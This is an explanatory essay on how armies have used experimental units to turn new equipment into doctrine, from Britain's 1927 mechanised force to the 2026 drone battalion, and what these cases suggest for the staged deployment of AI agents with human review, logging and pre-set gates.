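# Military experimental units as a model for the staged deployment of AI agents

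## What is an experimental unit, and why compare it with the rollout of an AI agent?

An experimental unit is a formation that an army sets aside to try out new equipment, organisation and methods. Its soldiers receive the new equipment before anyone else and work out how to fight with it, so that the army can decide whether and how to re-equip the rest of the force. A supermarket chain does something similar when it puts self-service tills into one branch and lets the staff there rearrange the shop and the shifts around them before it decides what to do in the other branches.

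In *When Mad Science Goes to War*, Carafano (2010) estimated that the US Army had tried an experimental formation about once a decade since the start of the twentieth century, and complained that generals usually tired of each one and forgot it. The recent units work mostly with drones and robots. *Across the Army, units lean into drone experimentation* (Defense One, 2024) describes Gainey Company, in the 82nd Airborne Division, as a hub for trying new technologies and tactics. A company in Georgia has formed the Army's first platoon of infantry and robots, and in January 2026 the Army assigned a whole battalion to devise drone tactics. *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that further formations for testing autonomous warfare followed in October.

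Companies and hospitals now face a related problem with AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with some freedom to act without approval. If a traveller asks for cheap flights to Lisbon, a chatbot produces a list, while an agent may search the airlines, check the traveller's calendar and pay for the ticket. Should organisations bring agents into real work the way an army brings in a new weapon, by having a designated group learn to use them first?

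### The terms

Doctrine is an organisation's written and taught guidance on how to act, including who decides what and when. A restaurant kitchen has a doctrine of sorts, in which one cook calls the orders and the head chef looks at every plate before it leaves.

Staged deployment means putting a system into real use in stages, each of which should limit harm and inform the next. In many countries, new drivers drive first with an instructor, then alone under restrictions, then freely. A gate is the decision point between two stages, together with its criteria and the person or body that decides. The driving test is a gate with published criteria and an examiner who gains nothing if the pupil passes.

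A step in an AI agent's rollout can be an access stage, which lets more people use the system, or a permission stage, which lets the agent do more without human approval. *AI Agents Don't Need Perfect Models* (2026), an unsigned blog essay, illustrates permission stages with three companies that use the same model for customer service but give it different permissions. The first lets the model draft replies to complaints, which an employee reviews and sends. The second lets it propose a refund that an employee must confirm. The third connects it to the payment system and lets it pay refunds on its own. If the first company extended its drafting tool from one call centre to ten, that would be an access stage.

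In statistics, an "experimental unit" is the smallest person, plot or group that an experimenter independently gives or denies a treatment. If an education authority draws lots to decide which of twenty schools get a new textbook, there are twenty experimental units, however many pupils read the book. By the same count, a drone battalion of 600 soldiers is one experimental unit. Calling the statistical idea a "unit of assignment" avoids confusion with the military term.

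### Why the surroundings of a tool matter

The comparison rests on the idea that a new tool's value and danger depend on the habits, authority and checks around it, and that people can work these out only by using the tool. The robot platoon in Georgia is a small, clear example. Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, describe how the company that hosts it, which the Army calls its only dedicated experimentation force, trained 18 infantry soldiers to send armed ground robots ahead of the riflemen, so that the enemy's first shots would hit machines instead of people. The soldiers learned to operate the equipment in a week and mastered it, including repairs, in about two. Their leaders then worked through the timing of robots and riflemen in exercises without troops, before the platoon fought an opposing force, a unit that plays a thinking enemy in exercises.

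With real riflemen in the field, the plan often failed because the lead platoon opened fire too early, before the robots had drawn the first contact. This lost the advantage the robots were meant to provide. The cause was the riflemen's habitual response to seeing an enemy, not the machinery, so more practice with the controls would not have helped. Young and Winstead give no count of how often this happened, but it happened even though the leaders had already studied timing on paper and on the ground.

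A slow approval process can also cancel a tool's benefit. At a two-week exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, new technology sped up the messages that pass targets to the artillery. Defense One's *How the Army's most tech-forward units are practicing for war* (2025) reported that approval to fire still took around an hour in some cases, because commanders were reluctant to accept the risk. General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, attributed the delay to a process that nobody had updated when the technology arrived. He may be right, though the delay also gives someone time to notice that the target is wrong. Whether to shorten it is a question of doctrine that faster messaging can't settle.

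The refund example has the same structure. A company cannot judge from a model's laboratory score whether the model is safe to use, because that depends on its access to the payment system. Nor can the company predict from the score how carefully an employee will read the two-hundredth draft of the afternoon, or whether a supervisor will dare to overrule a refund the software has recommended. Someone has to observe these things in the workplace.

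Different organisations may also learn different things from the same machine. The U.S. Army's *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization* describes how armies between the world wars fitted the tank into their doctrine and organisation in different ways. An organisation can therefore try out a tool and still not find the best way to use it.

### What a stage is for

A stage can serve three purposes. It can limit harm by restricting the number of people involved or the system's powers. It can produce knowledge if someone keeps records. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends logging an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and observations, and keeping the logs at least until the rollout is over, because nobody can trace a failure without them. A stage can also prepare the people who will work with the tool and those who will command or supervise them. Admiral William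 Moffett, who led American naval aviation between the wars, prepared future commanders by bringing aviators into the Navy's officer corps, so that they could rise to command carriers and fleets, as a Breaking Defense essay on lessons for military AI (2023) recounts.

One event sometimes serves several of these purposes. The Louisiana Maneuvers, huge American exercises held in 1941, showed that anti-tank guns worked against armoured vehicles and also helped turn recent civilians into an army (War on the Rocks, 2021). More often the purposes conflict. ALSSA, a US military centre that writes guidance for several services, warns of friction when an experiment runs at the same time as a training exercise. An experimenter would like a company to repeat one attack ten times with a single change, while its commander would rather it practised ten different attacks.

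A stage can even fulfil one purpose while doing nothing for another. In shadow mode, a system runs on live cases, and its outputs are recorded but not acted on. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes such a stage for software that helps write reports on medical scans. The software processes real examinations, but radiologists never see its output, so it cannot mislead them or hurt a patient. The hospital learns how well the system performs, but the radiologists don't learn when to distrust it, however long the stage lasts. If the hospital moved to the next stage on the basis of accuracy alone, its doctors would be unprepared. The proposal guards against this by making progress between phases depend on criteria fixed in advance, which cover human factors as well as technical and clinical performance.

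### Three traditions and five questions

Experimental units are the military's traditional form of staged deployment, from the British mechanised force of 1927 to the drone battalion of 2026. Soldiers in these units can change their methods during a trial, often while facing an opponent who is trying to beat them.

Medicine has the strictest tradition of staged testing. Drug developers move a new treatment through phases, from a few volunteers to large comparisons between patients, and a regulator decides whether they may sell it. Researchers have begun to apply the idea to software. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts trials of clinical AI into five steps, from tests on old data, through silent running on new cases, to semi-autonomous operation. For AI agents in hospitals, *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*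 (2026) proposes four phases, starting with an oversight body and a read-only shadow mode, so that hospitals can learn before they expand use.

Finally, AI labs release models in steps. A lab's own staff usually use a new model first, then selected outsiders, then the public, and labs have sometimes limited a model to a small group of users for months. The lab sees how people use the model and usually decides for itself when to release it more widely.

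These traditions grew up around different dangers, and their stages do not line up one to one. Five questions make it possible to compare them all the same:

- Who is exposed? The people who bear the cost of a failure may be soldiers, patients or customers, and some of them may never have agreed to it.
- What may change during the stage? Changing a drug halfway through a trial would spoil the result, whereas an experimental unit that never changed its methods would have little reason to exist.
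- What is the comparison? Without a baseline, meaning the result without the new technology, nobody can say how much of a good outcome the technology brought about.
- Which decision can the result alter? If the wider rollout will go ahead whatever happens, the stage may still limit harm or train people, but nobody will act on its findings.
- What does the stage leave unseen? Rare failures are the obvious candidates, along with anything that appears only at a larger scale or after a longer time.

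The questions can be applied to the drone battalion. According to GovConWire's *Army Drone Battalion to Refocus on Airborne Infantry Role*, a trade-press summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, the Army drew about 600 soldiers from the 173rd Airborne Brigade, so they and their brigade bore the burden. The battalion could change almost anything about its tactics, since its task was to turn lessons from Ukraine into methods for a whole brigade. An ordinary airborne battalion in the same exercise would have been a natural baseline. The Army could not learn from months of exercises how the tactics would fare against an enemy who adapts during a real war, or when used by soldiers with less time to learn them.

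The question about decisions is harder to answer. The Army had set no timeline for the battalion's mission. ABC News' *Army will shut down a unit in Europe* (2026) reported that the Army's top general directed the battalion in August 2026 to return to traditional infantry roles. The battalion still had a major exercise in Germany ahead of it, after which it would report its findings "to inform force design and future experimentation". Those findings could affect what other units receive, but they would come too late to affect the battalion's own future. GovConWire attributes the decision to a "back-to-basics" policy for the whole Army, which is not a standard that a drone trial could meet or fail. According to Sampson (2026), in *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit*, a group of lawmakers from both parties then asked the Army to explain the closure. If the Army had written down at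 the start when it would review the unit, and by what criteria, it would have had an answer ready.

### An analogy, and its nearest relatives

Treating the rollout of AI agents like the work of an experimental unit is an analogy, not an established method. Success with tanks or drones is no evidence that the approach would work for software that handles refunds, so each similarity needs to be tested separately.

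Nobody seems to have explicitly proposed experimental units as a model for introducing AI agents, though a less visible proposal may well exist. Several writers have come close. *AI Agents Don't Need Perfect Models* draws lessons for companies from the US military's rules on adopting AI, but not from its experimental formations. In *The Stance*, Marshall (2026), a retired Army officer, argues from 75 days of running many agents at once that AI needs doctrine, process discipline and quality assurance more than it needs intelligence. An essay in *War on the Rocks* urges the Pentagon to organise agents under commanders and qualify the agents on real missions.

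Others have proposed places where the armed forces themselves could learn to use AI. Breaking Defense (2020) reported the idea of giving it first to the opposing force at the Army's main training centre, so that visiting units would learn from losing to it. Jensen (2025), in *Building a New Brain*, proposes turning military schools into "battle labs" for AI. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, call for sustained experimentation with AI agents in military staffs; Strohmeyer works for the AI company Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the question. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes a working precedent, in which the 18th Airborne Corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System, an AI system for targeting. The corps was a regular command, though, not one the Army had set aside for experiments.

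Some people doubt that AI belongs in a special unit. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI is "like electricity", because many different systems will need it, and that the Pentagon too readily builds standalone programmes around new technologies (*What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*). If Clark is right, one unit's lessons may not apply widely, and each kind of workplace will have to do some of the learning itself. The Army seems to want both special units and wider adoption. *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reports that in the same month the Army created its new test formations, its acting secretary ordered planners to build autonomous capability into at least six kinds of formation, from aviation to supply.

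Speed is a harder problem. Carafano warned in 2010 that commercial technology is out of date by the time the Army adopts it, and AI models change faster than the mobile phones he had in mind. According to *AI Agents Don't Need Perfect Models*, a 2026 Pentagon memorandum requires the department to have the latest models ready for use within thirty days of their public release. The drone battalion, by contrast, had been at work for about seven months when it was ordered to stop.

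## How does an experimental unit turn new equipment into doctrine?

Britain's mechanised force of 1927 and the American helicopter division of 1963 had longer than the drone battalion, roughly two years each, and both left their armies with ways of fighting that nobody had written down before. Neither followed a set procedure, but the work ran in much the same order:

1. The army names a unit and a commander, and hands over the new equipment or a stand-in for it.
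2. The soldiers train with it, first in small groups and then as a whole unit.
3. The unit fights an exercise against an opponent who chooses his own moves.
4. Commanders, umpires and staff officers work out what happened and why.
5. The unit changes its organisation, procedures or equipment, and goes back to the exercise ground.
6. Someone writes down the methods that worked, first for the unit and later for the whole army.
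7. The army adopts the new organisation, takes over parts of it, or disbands the unit.

The opponent needs to be free to choose his own actions because he doesn't share the planners' assumptions. He may march all night while the new unit sleeps, whereas a scripted enemy attacks only at the places and times in the script.

Repeated testing lets the unit act on what it learns. In *The “Golden Age” Begins, 1963-1972*, Harry Kinnard recalls deciding against a pass-or-fail test for the helicopter division he commanded. A board had designed the division in a hurry, so failure might have discredited that design without teaching the Army much about helicopters. His staff looked for faults in equipment, tactics and organisation, corrected them as well as they could, and tested again. The drawback is that a unit is hard to measure when it keeps changing.

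### Britain's Experimental Mechanised Force, 1927 to 1929

The British Army's biggest exercise since 1914, held in September 1925, had exposed the need for such a unit. The Army owned much of the equipment for mobile warfare but had no agreed idea of how to use it together. One general moved his infantry and his cavalry's horses by lorry. The infantry got off seven to ten miles short of their starting positions and arrived too late, and the horses got mixed up with the infantry's transport. His opponent sent a tank battalion on a thirty-mile sweep around the flank but failed to pin the enemy with his infantry, so the enemy withdrew.

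The War Office announced an experimental force in March 1926 and then hesitated for a year. It wanted Colonel J. F. C. Fuller, a leading tank theorist, to command the force, but expected him also to run an infantry brigade and a garrison without extra staff. Fuller declined because he would have had too little time for the experiment. Basil Liddell Hart, a retired officer and journalist, then accused the Army in the *Daily Telegraph* of going back on its promise, and the Army publicly committed itself to the force. The force formed on Salisbury Plain on 1 May 1927 under Robert Collins, an infantryman.

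General George Milne, the head of the Army, was wary of the theorists who wanted an army of tanks alone, and he gave the force a mix of units. Armoured cars and tankettes, which were tiny armoured vehicles with a crew of one or two, scouted. A battalion of 45 medium tanks provided the striking power. The force also had a machine-gun battalion in half-tracks and lorries, engineers, and several kinds of artillery, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) sent squadrons to the exercises. By 1928 the force had 280 vehicles of fifteen designs. The soldiers spent the first summer learning to use the new equipment in their own units, and the force began to train as a whole on 19 August.

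In the main exercise of 1927, Collins faced an infantry division under Major-General John Burnett-Stuart, together with a cavalry brigade. The two sides started 35 miles apart, and the infantry had to capture high ground near Andover. The first day went as tank advocates had hoped. Collins's fastest vehicles dodged the cavalry patrols, covered 40 miles and seized the bridges the rest of the force needed. Armoured cars then held up the head of the infantry column while aircraft attacked it from low altitude and tanks struck its flank.

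That night the mechanised force camped while the infantry kept moving. Scouts spotted the march but had no radio, so they sent a despatch rider, whose motorcycle broke down. By the time the report reached Collins, half the infantry column had crossed the River Avon. Part of the column reached the high ground the next day and won the contest, even though Collins's vehicles had surrounded it and were counter-attacking.

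Afterwards, Collins discussed his force's difficulties and its vulnerability to anti-tank guns and artillery. Burnett-Stuart, who had just beaten that force, said the Army should treat the tank as the main arm on the battlefield rather than as support for infantry. The findings from the two years of exercises fall into two groups, and one finding belongs to both.

| Finding | Concerns | What followed |
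|---|---|---|
| Tanks bogged down in soft ground | Machines | The manual of 1929 warned of their limited mobility across country |
| Tanks were vulnerable to anti-tank guns and artillery | Machines | The manual warned of severe losses in frontal attacks without covering fire |
| The Army had too few light tanks and tankettes | Machines | Milne postponed the next experimental brigade |
| Scouts could not report quickly | Machines and command | Trials in 1931 concentrated on radio and signals |
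| Units attacked with poor coordination and too little supporting fire | Command | The General Staff criticised both in a training memorandum in early 1928 |
| RAF aircraft might be elsewhere when the force needed them | Command | The Army could not base its plans on air support |

A radio would have carried the scouts' report, but a second rider probably would have too, and that required only an order to send urgent news twice. The problem with the RAF had even less to do with equipment. The aircraft had performed well and Collins believed in low-level attack, but the RAF was independent and decided for itself where its squadrons went, so better aircraft would not have solved the problem.

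The Army suspended the force at the end of 1928 because it believed it could learn little more from it in its existing form, and disbanded it in February 1929. The next month Colonel Charles Broad produced the War Office's first manual on armoured warfare, which officers called the Purple Primer after its cover. Its title included the word "provisional", and it told officers to keep an open mind because equipment and tactics were still changing. It explained that fast formations could not live off the countryside and needed their own supply of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

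Whoever writes the manual decides which lessons the rest of the army will read, and this manual also went beyond the trials. It gave five pages to armoured brigades attacking on their own and half a page to attacks alongside infantry and cavalry, although the force of 1927 had combined tanks with infantry machine-gunners, artillery and engineers.

In 1931 Broad took command of an experimental brigade of tanks and machine-gun carriers, with no supporting arms. He concentrated on control, using signal flags as well as radios in the command vehicles and the company commanders' vehicles. After two weeks the brigade manoeuvred in formation before the Army Council, the Army's governing body, and held together through a bank of fog. Four years after the broken motorcycle, one officer could direct a tank brigade on the move.

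Sceptics have long doubted how much such exercises could teach. Some officers at the War Office questioned the realism of the 1927 exercise at the time. The historian John Plant argued in 2014 that the forces had manoeuvred over Salisbury Plain or along roads, without minefields, broken bridges or other obstacles. Engineers therefore had nothing to clear and infantry did not need to take control of the ground, so the exercises could not show how much the tanks would depend on engineers and infantry.

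The objection is sound, but it weakens some findings more than others. A force that loses messages and bogs down its tanks on familiar ground in peacetime is unlikely to do better under fire, so the failures remain informative. The successes are less reliable. Plant's criticism applies uncomfortably well to the manual's half-page on cooperation and to Broad's brigade, which had no infantry.

The Army later made the exercises harder. In September 1934 Burnett-Stuart, who thought a larger mechanised force had neglected its supplies, set it a long approach march and a defended canal to cross. Its opponents planted mines and blocked roads, and the umpires ruled that air attack had forced it to retreat. Liddell Hart complained that the rules had favoured the other side. Percy Hobart, who commanded the tanks, accepted the bias as necessary to restore the morale of the troops without vehicles, who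 had been losing to his brigade all summer, but it made the exercise less useful as a test. The historian J. P. Harris concluded in 1995 that the General Staff still favoured armour afterwards. In October 1934 the head of the Army decided to form a permanent mobile division, though the Army did not have enough equipment for it until late 1937.

### The 11th Air Assault Division, 1963 to 1965

The American trial began in April 1962, when Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the Army to rethink its use of aircraft and warned that he would be disappointed by proposals "to procure more of the same". The Army set up a board under Lieutenant General Hamilton Howze on 3 May, with a staff of 199 officers, 41 enlisted soldiers and 53 civilians, according to Army Aviation. Thomas Graves writes in *Transforming the Force* (2017), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, that the board used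 war games and simulations and had only about two months to investigate, because the printers needed its report by 1 August.

The Howze Board designed a division with 459 aircraft and 1,113 ground vehicles, compared with 3,452 ground vehicles in an ordinary infantry division. *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments* (Stockfisch, 1994) reports that the board wanted to convert five of the Army's sixteen active divisions, and that the Air Force created its own board to refute the plan. The Army received permission to test one division and formed the 11th Air Assault Division (Test) at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February 1963.

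Edward Rowny, an officer who had run helicopter trials in Vietnam, recalled in an interview that the test division was to "grow by stages", from a battalion to a brigade to a full division. Lieutenant Colonel John Hennessey, who had already commanded troops in the Howze Board's trials, led the first battalion. His soldiers practised in platoons, then in companies, then as a battalion, and the procedures they worked out became the starting point for the units that joined later. The 2nd Infantry Division, at the same post, lent troops and took over routine administration, which left the test division free to experiment.

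Two large exercises took place during this growth. Air Assault I, in September 1963, put one battalion in the field while a skeleton headquarters stood in for the rest of the division. According to the Combat Studies Institute's *Sixty Years of Reorganizing for Combat* (1999), the brigade commander tried out a flying command post, a radio-equipped helicopter that also carried his operations officer, an artillery officer and an officer who directed air strikes. The aim was to find the right sequence of steps for an assault, including how to fly in formation and suppress enemy fire at the landing zone.

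Air Assault II began in October 1964 and lasted four weeks. About 35,000 people took part in the Carolinas, with the 82nd Airborne Division as the opponent. A hurricane grounded the region's airlines at the start, yet Kinnard moved an infantry brigade more than 100 nautical miles in 120 helicopters and began only an hour late. The Combat Studies Institute nevertheless lists bad weather among the division's weaknesses, along with poor ground mobility and vulnerability to armour. The two accounts are compatible because a division can fly through one storm successfully and still be limited by weather.

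The commander of the 82nd Airborne praised the concept but warned that some of the techniques "would be unacceptably hazardous in actual combat". Kinnard had doubts about firepower, which is hard to judge without live ammunition. His side also had a large stake in success. In *11th Air Assault Division (Test)*, Albertson quotes the commander of the division's aviation group, who expected that after a failure "we will go back to flying Piper Cubs", the light aircraft the Army had used in the Second World War.

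### What the helicopter division changed

Graves's U.S. Army War College monograph sorts the division's work into the categories the US Army uses to describe any change in how it fights, including doctrine, training, leadership, organisation and equipment. These categories help show that little of the work concerned the helicopter itself.

The division's doctrine had to specify who could make which decisions. Army regulations prohibited formation flying except in the most unusual circumstances and set minimum weather conditions for flight. Kinnard got permission to fly in formation and had the weather rules relaxed. He then let local commanders decide whether to fly, because the weather is seldom equally bad across an area of operations. Battalion commanders, however, kept control of their companies, even where this conflicted with the published manual, because the division concluded that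 companies were too vulnerable on landing to act alone.

Soldiers first practiced getting on and off a helicopter and preparing loads to hang beneath it, and by the end whole brigades were training. They also had to learn to plan in flight routes and minutes of flying time instead of the miles and bridges they were used to.

The division had unusually good leaders. The Army picked Kinnard, who had learned to fly helicopters and tried landing troops on rooftops, and he and his subordinates picked many of their officers. This sped up the experiment, but it also means the division got its results with better officers than most divisions could expect to have.

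The organisation grew heavier where the board had been too optimistic. By July 1965 the design had 1,600 ground vehicles, 434 aircraft, and a support command with its own supply, medical and maintenance battalions. It no longer included a battalion of nuclear rockets. The exercises had shown that fighting units could outrun their supplies, which is easy to miss in a plan.

The division changed its equipment to suit its method. Kinnard ruled that it was better off without anything its large transport helicopter, the Chinook, could not carry on a sling. Light shelters replaced huge maintenance vans. Helicopters carried fuel and crews to temporary refuelling points near the fighting. One battalion mounted rockets on its helicopters and used them as flying artillery.

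After the last exercise, it was still uncertain whether the Army would adopt any of this. Stockfisch thinks the testing was too short and improvised to settle the dispute, and that the build-up of American troops in Vietnam settled it. On 1 July 1965 the Army combined the test division with an air transport brigade and parts of the 2nd Infantry Division to form the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile). It received orders for Vietnam on 28 July.

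The Army then deployed the division without many of its most experienced people. Because President Johnson did not declare a state of emergency, the Army could not extend soldiers' service, and anyone with less than 60 days left stayed behind. The division deployed at 70 per cent of its strength, as Graves recounts in the U.S. Army War College monograph. It had lost nearly 2,700 people, including many pilots and mechanics, and often those who had practised the new methods longest. The infantry also received an unfamiliar rifle about ten days before departure.

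### Why some lessons spread and others did not

In November 1965 a battalion of the division landed at a clearing called X-Ray in Vietnam's Ia Drang valley. Artillery shelled the area first. Rocket helicopters then attacked it for thirty seconds, and armed escorts flew in just ahead of the troop carriers, firing their guns. The timing had to be exact, and the battalion's operations officer called it the "hairiest part of any operation".

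The Army's manual did not explain how to coordinate the shelling until the edition of October 1967, almost two years after the battle. In the previous edition, from September 1963, preparing a landing zone meant finding obstructions and marking or removing them. In the U.S. Army War College monograph, Graves attributes the delay to the Army having no mechanism for turning the test division's procedures into doctrine for everyone else. Distance does not explain it, because the office responsible for airmobile doctrine was at Fort Benning, the same post as the division.

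Until then, the lessons spread mainly through people. The test division formed and trained six airmobile companies for Vietnam, and soldiers who had served there came to Fort Benning and later went back. This spread the lessons quickly but unevenly. Helicopter crews learned the habits of the infantry they usually carried and had to work differently when they joined another unit. Most leaders also spent only a year with a combat unit in Vietnam, so units kept losing their knowledge when they went home.

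Limited resources kept the Army from fully adopting other lessons. The board had wanted five air assault divisions within five years, but the second arrived only in June 1968 because aircraft and pilots were scarce. The Army never formed the brigade of attack aircraft as the board had proposed it. Techniques were easier to copy than whole formations. By Kinnard's account, every American division in Vietnam became airmobile to some degree, using whatever helicopters it could get.

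Britain's manual appeared within weeks of the force's end, but for years most officers had few chances to practise what it described. In the American case, practice spread quickly and the written guidance lagged behind. A company that introduces AI agents would probably face the American problem, because it can copy the software to every office in a day, but the knowledge of when to overrule it stays with the people who ran the trial.

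### The 9th Infantry Division's test bed

In 1980 the US Army tried again. Its chief of staff, General Edward Meyer, wanted a division light enough to fly to the Middle East and strong enough to fight tanks there. He chose the 9th Infantry Division at Fort Lewis, Washington, and told it to design itself with help from a new organisation, the High Technology Test Bed. *Motorized Experience of the 9th Infantry Division* (Bowman, Kendall and Saunders, 1989) collects the division's own account of the decade that followed.

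Meyer reversed the usual order of development by having the division work out how it wanted to fight before looking for equipment to match. In the meantime, the division used substitutes. It leased 120 dune buggies of a type that the Navy had found too quick to hit on its own test range, and it used modified pickup trucks in place of infantry carriers. The experiment, with its soldiers in dune buggies and gliders, looked "mad" to Carafano, but he approves of such experiments and thinks that using a real unit with real soldiers is the best way to develop equipment outside battle.

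The division faced thinking opponents in its exercises. In 1984 its test brigade bypassed defenders in fixed positions and won with no advantage in strength. Units that could no longer manoeuvre were destroyed when they met a prepared enemy. The next year the brigade held its own against an armoured cavalry regiment in Texas. This was respectable work by the standards of the learning cycle, but the division never became the formation Meyer had imagined.

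One reason was the loss of its sponsor. General John Wickham, who succeeded Meyer in 1983, wanted a different light division, of 10,000 soldiers, and the Army gave that priority. The Combat Studies Institute writes that the effort collapsed when Meyer retired. According to the division's own chronology, however, Wickham approved its final design in December 1984. The division became fully operational in October 1986, but it had missile-carrying trucks in place of the armoured gun vehicle at the centre of the design. Without Meyer, the unit lacked the priority it needed to obtain its equipment.

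The division also suffered from a lack of money and poor timing. Congress refused to pay for a purpose-built successor to the dune buggy. The Army approved the armoured gun vehicle, then stopped its development when budgets tightened. Bowman and colleagues think the division acted too late, because the Army could have bought such vehicles during the defence build-up of the early 1980s. By the time the design was ready, planners had also become less concerned about the Middle East. The 11th Air Assault Division had been luckier, because a war in which the Army needed helicopters began as its tests ended.

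The Air Force opposed the American helicopter division from outside the Army. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1964 that Army officers disagreed about the Howze Board's ideas, but that nobody questioned the support the test division was getting. The other American division, the 9th, competed mainly with another Army division, which had a claim on the same money and the backing of the serving chief of staff. Britain's force also met resistance inside its own army, from cavalry officers who still saw a place for the horse, but Milne remained in charge throughout the force's trials.

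The Combat Studies Institute compared twelve American reorganisations and concluded that a change imposed from above, without wide support in the Army, fails when the person behind it leaves. The helicopter division partly contradicts this, since McNamara had pushed it from above. But the Howze Board included senior officers from the infantry and armour schools, which gave two powerful branches a stake in the result, and the division reached Vietnam while McNamara was still in office. Meyer, by contrast, had deliberately worked around the usual channels to save time, so fewer people had a reason to continue after he left.

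The 9th Division also had to stay ready for war while it experimented. The command responsible for its readiness refused to let it test its new brigade at the National Training Center, the Army's main exercise ground in California. The Army did let the digitised brigade of 1997 test there. The 11th Air Assault Division as a whole did not have to stay ready for war, but Kinnard kept losing trained people and aircraft to Vietnam up to the final exercise.

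Parts of the 9th Division's work still spread to the rest of the Army. Bowman and colleagues list a training programme for anti-tank missile crews, an air-defence missile on a light vehicle, a 19-man team for deceiving the enemy, and the forward support battalion, which combines a brigade's supply and maintenance services in one unit. The division had an interest in counting its successes, but by 1989 the Army was already introducing these things elsewhere. They could work in an ordinary division, whereas the 9th's fast attacks on enemy armour depended on vehicles that never arrived. In December 1988 the Army converted one of the division's remaining brigades into a heavy one.

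## How good is the evidence that experimental units produce?

The helicopter division of 1963 and the 9th Infantry Division kept changing, which made their progress hard to measure. In March 1997 the US Army tried to measure the benefit of new equipment directly. It sent a brigade equipped with computers to exercise against a practised opponent in the Californian desert, and compared the result with earlier exercises. The Pentagon's test office found no gain in how well the brigade fought, but the Army called the event a success and went on to equip a whole division.

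### Exercises and experiments

An exercise trains people, whereas an experiment answers a question, and whoever runs it has to be prepared for an unwelcome answer. A school fire drill is an exercise, but it becomes an experiment if the head teacher locks one staircase to find out whether everyone can still get out in four minutes.

Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman (2021), in *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)*, distinguish military experiments from exercises. In an experiment, which they call "safe to fail", experimenters push a unit and its equipment until something breaks, so the unit often loses. In an exercise, which "must not fail", controllers put a unit that has gone astray back on track, and the scenario usually ends with an American victory. Commanders are used to exercises, and they may take a failed experiment as a judgement on how well they prepared their soldiers.

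The three writers drew on a 2019 trial in which the Army combined a cyber and electronic warfare experiment, which had 17 objectives of its own, with an exercise alongside Japanese forces. Sometimes the soldiers did not take the action the experimenters were waiting to observe, and the control team had to prompt them again. Prompting kept the experiment on schedule, but it could also have hidden a useful result, such as that soldiers don't use a new device until someone reminds them.

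A demonstration is meant to show an audience that something can work. Strayer (1999), an Army captain, recounts in *The Use of Advanced Warfighting Experiments to Support Acquisition Decisions* that the Army first called its trials of digital equipment demonstrations. General Gordon Sullivan, who had launched the programme, thought a demonstration would satisfy nobody, and the Army began calling the trials experiments. Strayer found that the planning documents still used "gaining insight", "evaluation" and "validation" without defining them. The differences between these terms matter because officers who set out to validate a system already expect it to pass.

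### The digitised brigade

The hypothesis behind the Army's Task Force XXI trial was that a brigade would destroy more of the enemy, lose less of its own force and operate faster if computers linked all its parts. The Army called these gains lethality, survivability and tempo. Strayer writes that the trial was meant to produce enough data to justify digital equipment and to guide later purchases.

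The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, had already criticised the plan in *Battlefield Automation* (1995). It objected that the experiments had no specific, measurable goals, and that the Army was planning a brigade trial costing $258 million before it had run a successful battalion trial. A measurable goal would have been a figure set beforehand, such as losing a fifth fewer vehicles. Without one, supporters can claim an experiment was worthwhile whether it produced a small gain or a large loss.

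The brigade came from the 4th Infantry Division in Texas, which had been training with the equipment since early 1996. Hanna (1997), in *Task Force XXI*, explains that each vehicle had a screen showing the position of every friendly unit and known enemy. Soldiers and contractors fitted more than 7,000 pieces of equipment and converted over 900 vehicles into more than 180 configurations. Hanna puts the brigade at 5,000 soldiers, while the Associated Press reported 6,000. The planners started with 93 new technologies and dropped some; Hanna counts 72 new devices and concepts in the trial.

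The opponent was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at the National Training Center. Strayer notes that the centre makes its battles so hard that a visiting brigade is unlikely to win any one of them. A defeat would therefore have been weak evidence of whether the computers helped, so the Army used exercises held before the digital equipment arrived as a baseline.

Electronic equipment recorded the vehicles' movements, who hit whom, and the radio traffic, but these measurements mostly concerned the central network. For nearly everything else, the assessors relied on expert observers and surveys of the soldiers. The planners admitted in advance that the trial would not produce objective data to support a decision about most of the technologies.

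### The test office's finding and the Army's reply

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is part of the Pentagon but separate from the officials who buy weapons. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress created it in 1983 after reports that those officials had conflicts of interest in overseeing tests and that troops were receiving systems that performed poorly.

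Two months after the trial, the office's internal review reached the press. The Associated Press (1997) quoted its main finding of "no increase in lethality, survivability or Optempo" attributable to digitisation. The reviewers also described rampant computer malfunctions and dozens of contractors who had to live and work with the troops to keep the systems running.

The brigade had 32 friendly-fire kills, compared with 28 in the three previous exercises. The Associated Press described the new figure as three times higher, which makes sense only if 28 is the total for all three, about nine each. The result was awkward because the screens were supposed to show soldiers where their own side was. Hanna suggests that soldiers had little time to look at them during battle.

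A sergeant speaking for the 4th Division replied that the reviewers had missed the point, because this was "an experiment, not a pass/fail situation". Kinnard had said much the same about his helicopters. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to improve the equipment. But the Army also wanted the trial to support purchases, and it could do that only if poor results would have counted against them.

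General William Hartzog, who headed the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, gave a more favorable account. According to his figures, quoted in Strayer's thesis, about 85 per cent of the prototypes met their requirements, 10 per cent needed improvement, and 5 per cent were premature ideas. This does not contradict the test office, because a radio can meet its requirements for range and speed even if the brigade using it loses as many tanks as before.

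Hanna also judged the trial a success. The brigade had seen its opponent's movements well enough to gain some excellent opportunities but had not always taken them, probably because the soldiers lacked experience with the equipment. He may have been right, but there was no way to check because of how the trial was designed.

### Why the trial could not settle the argument

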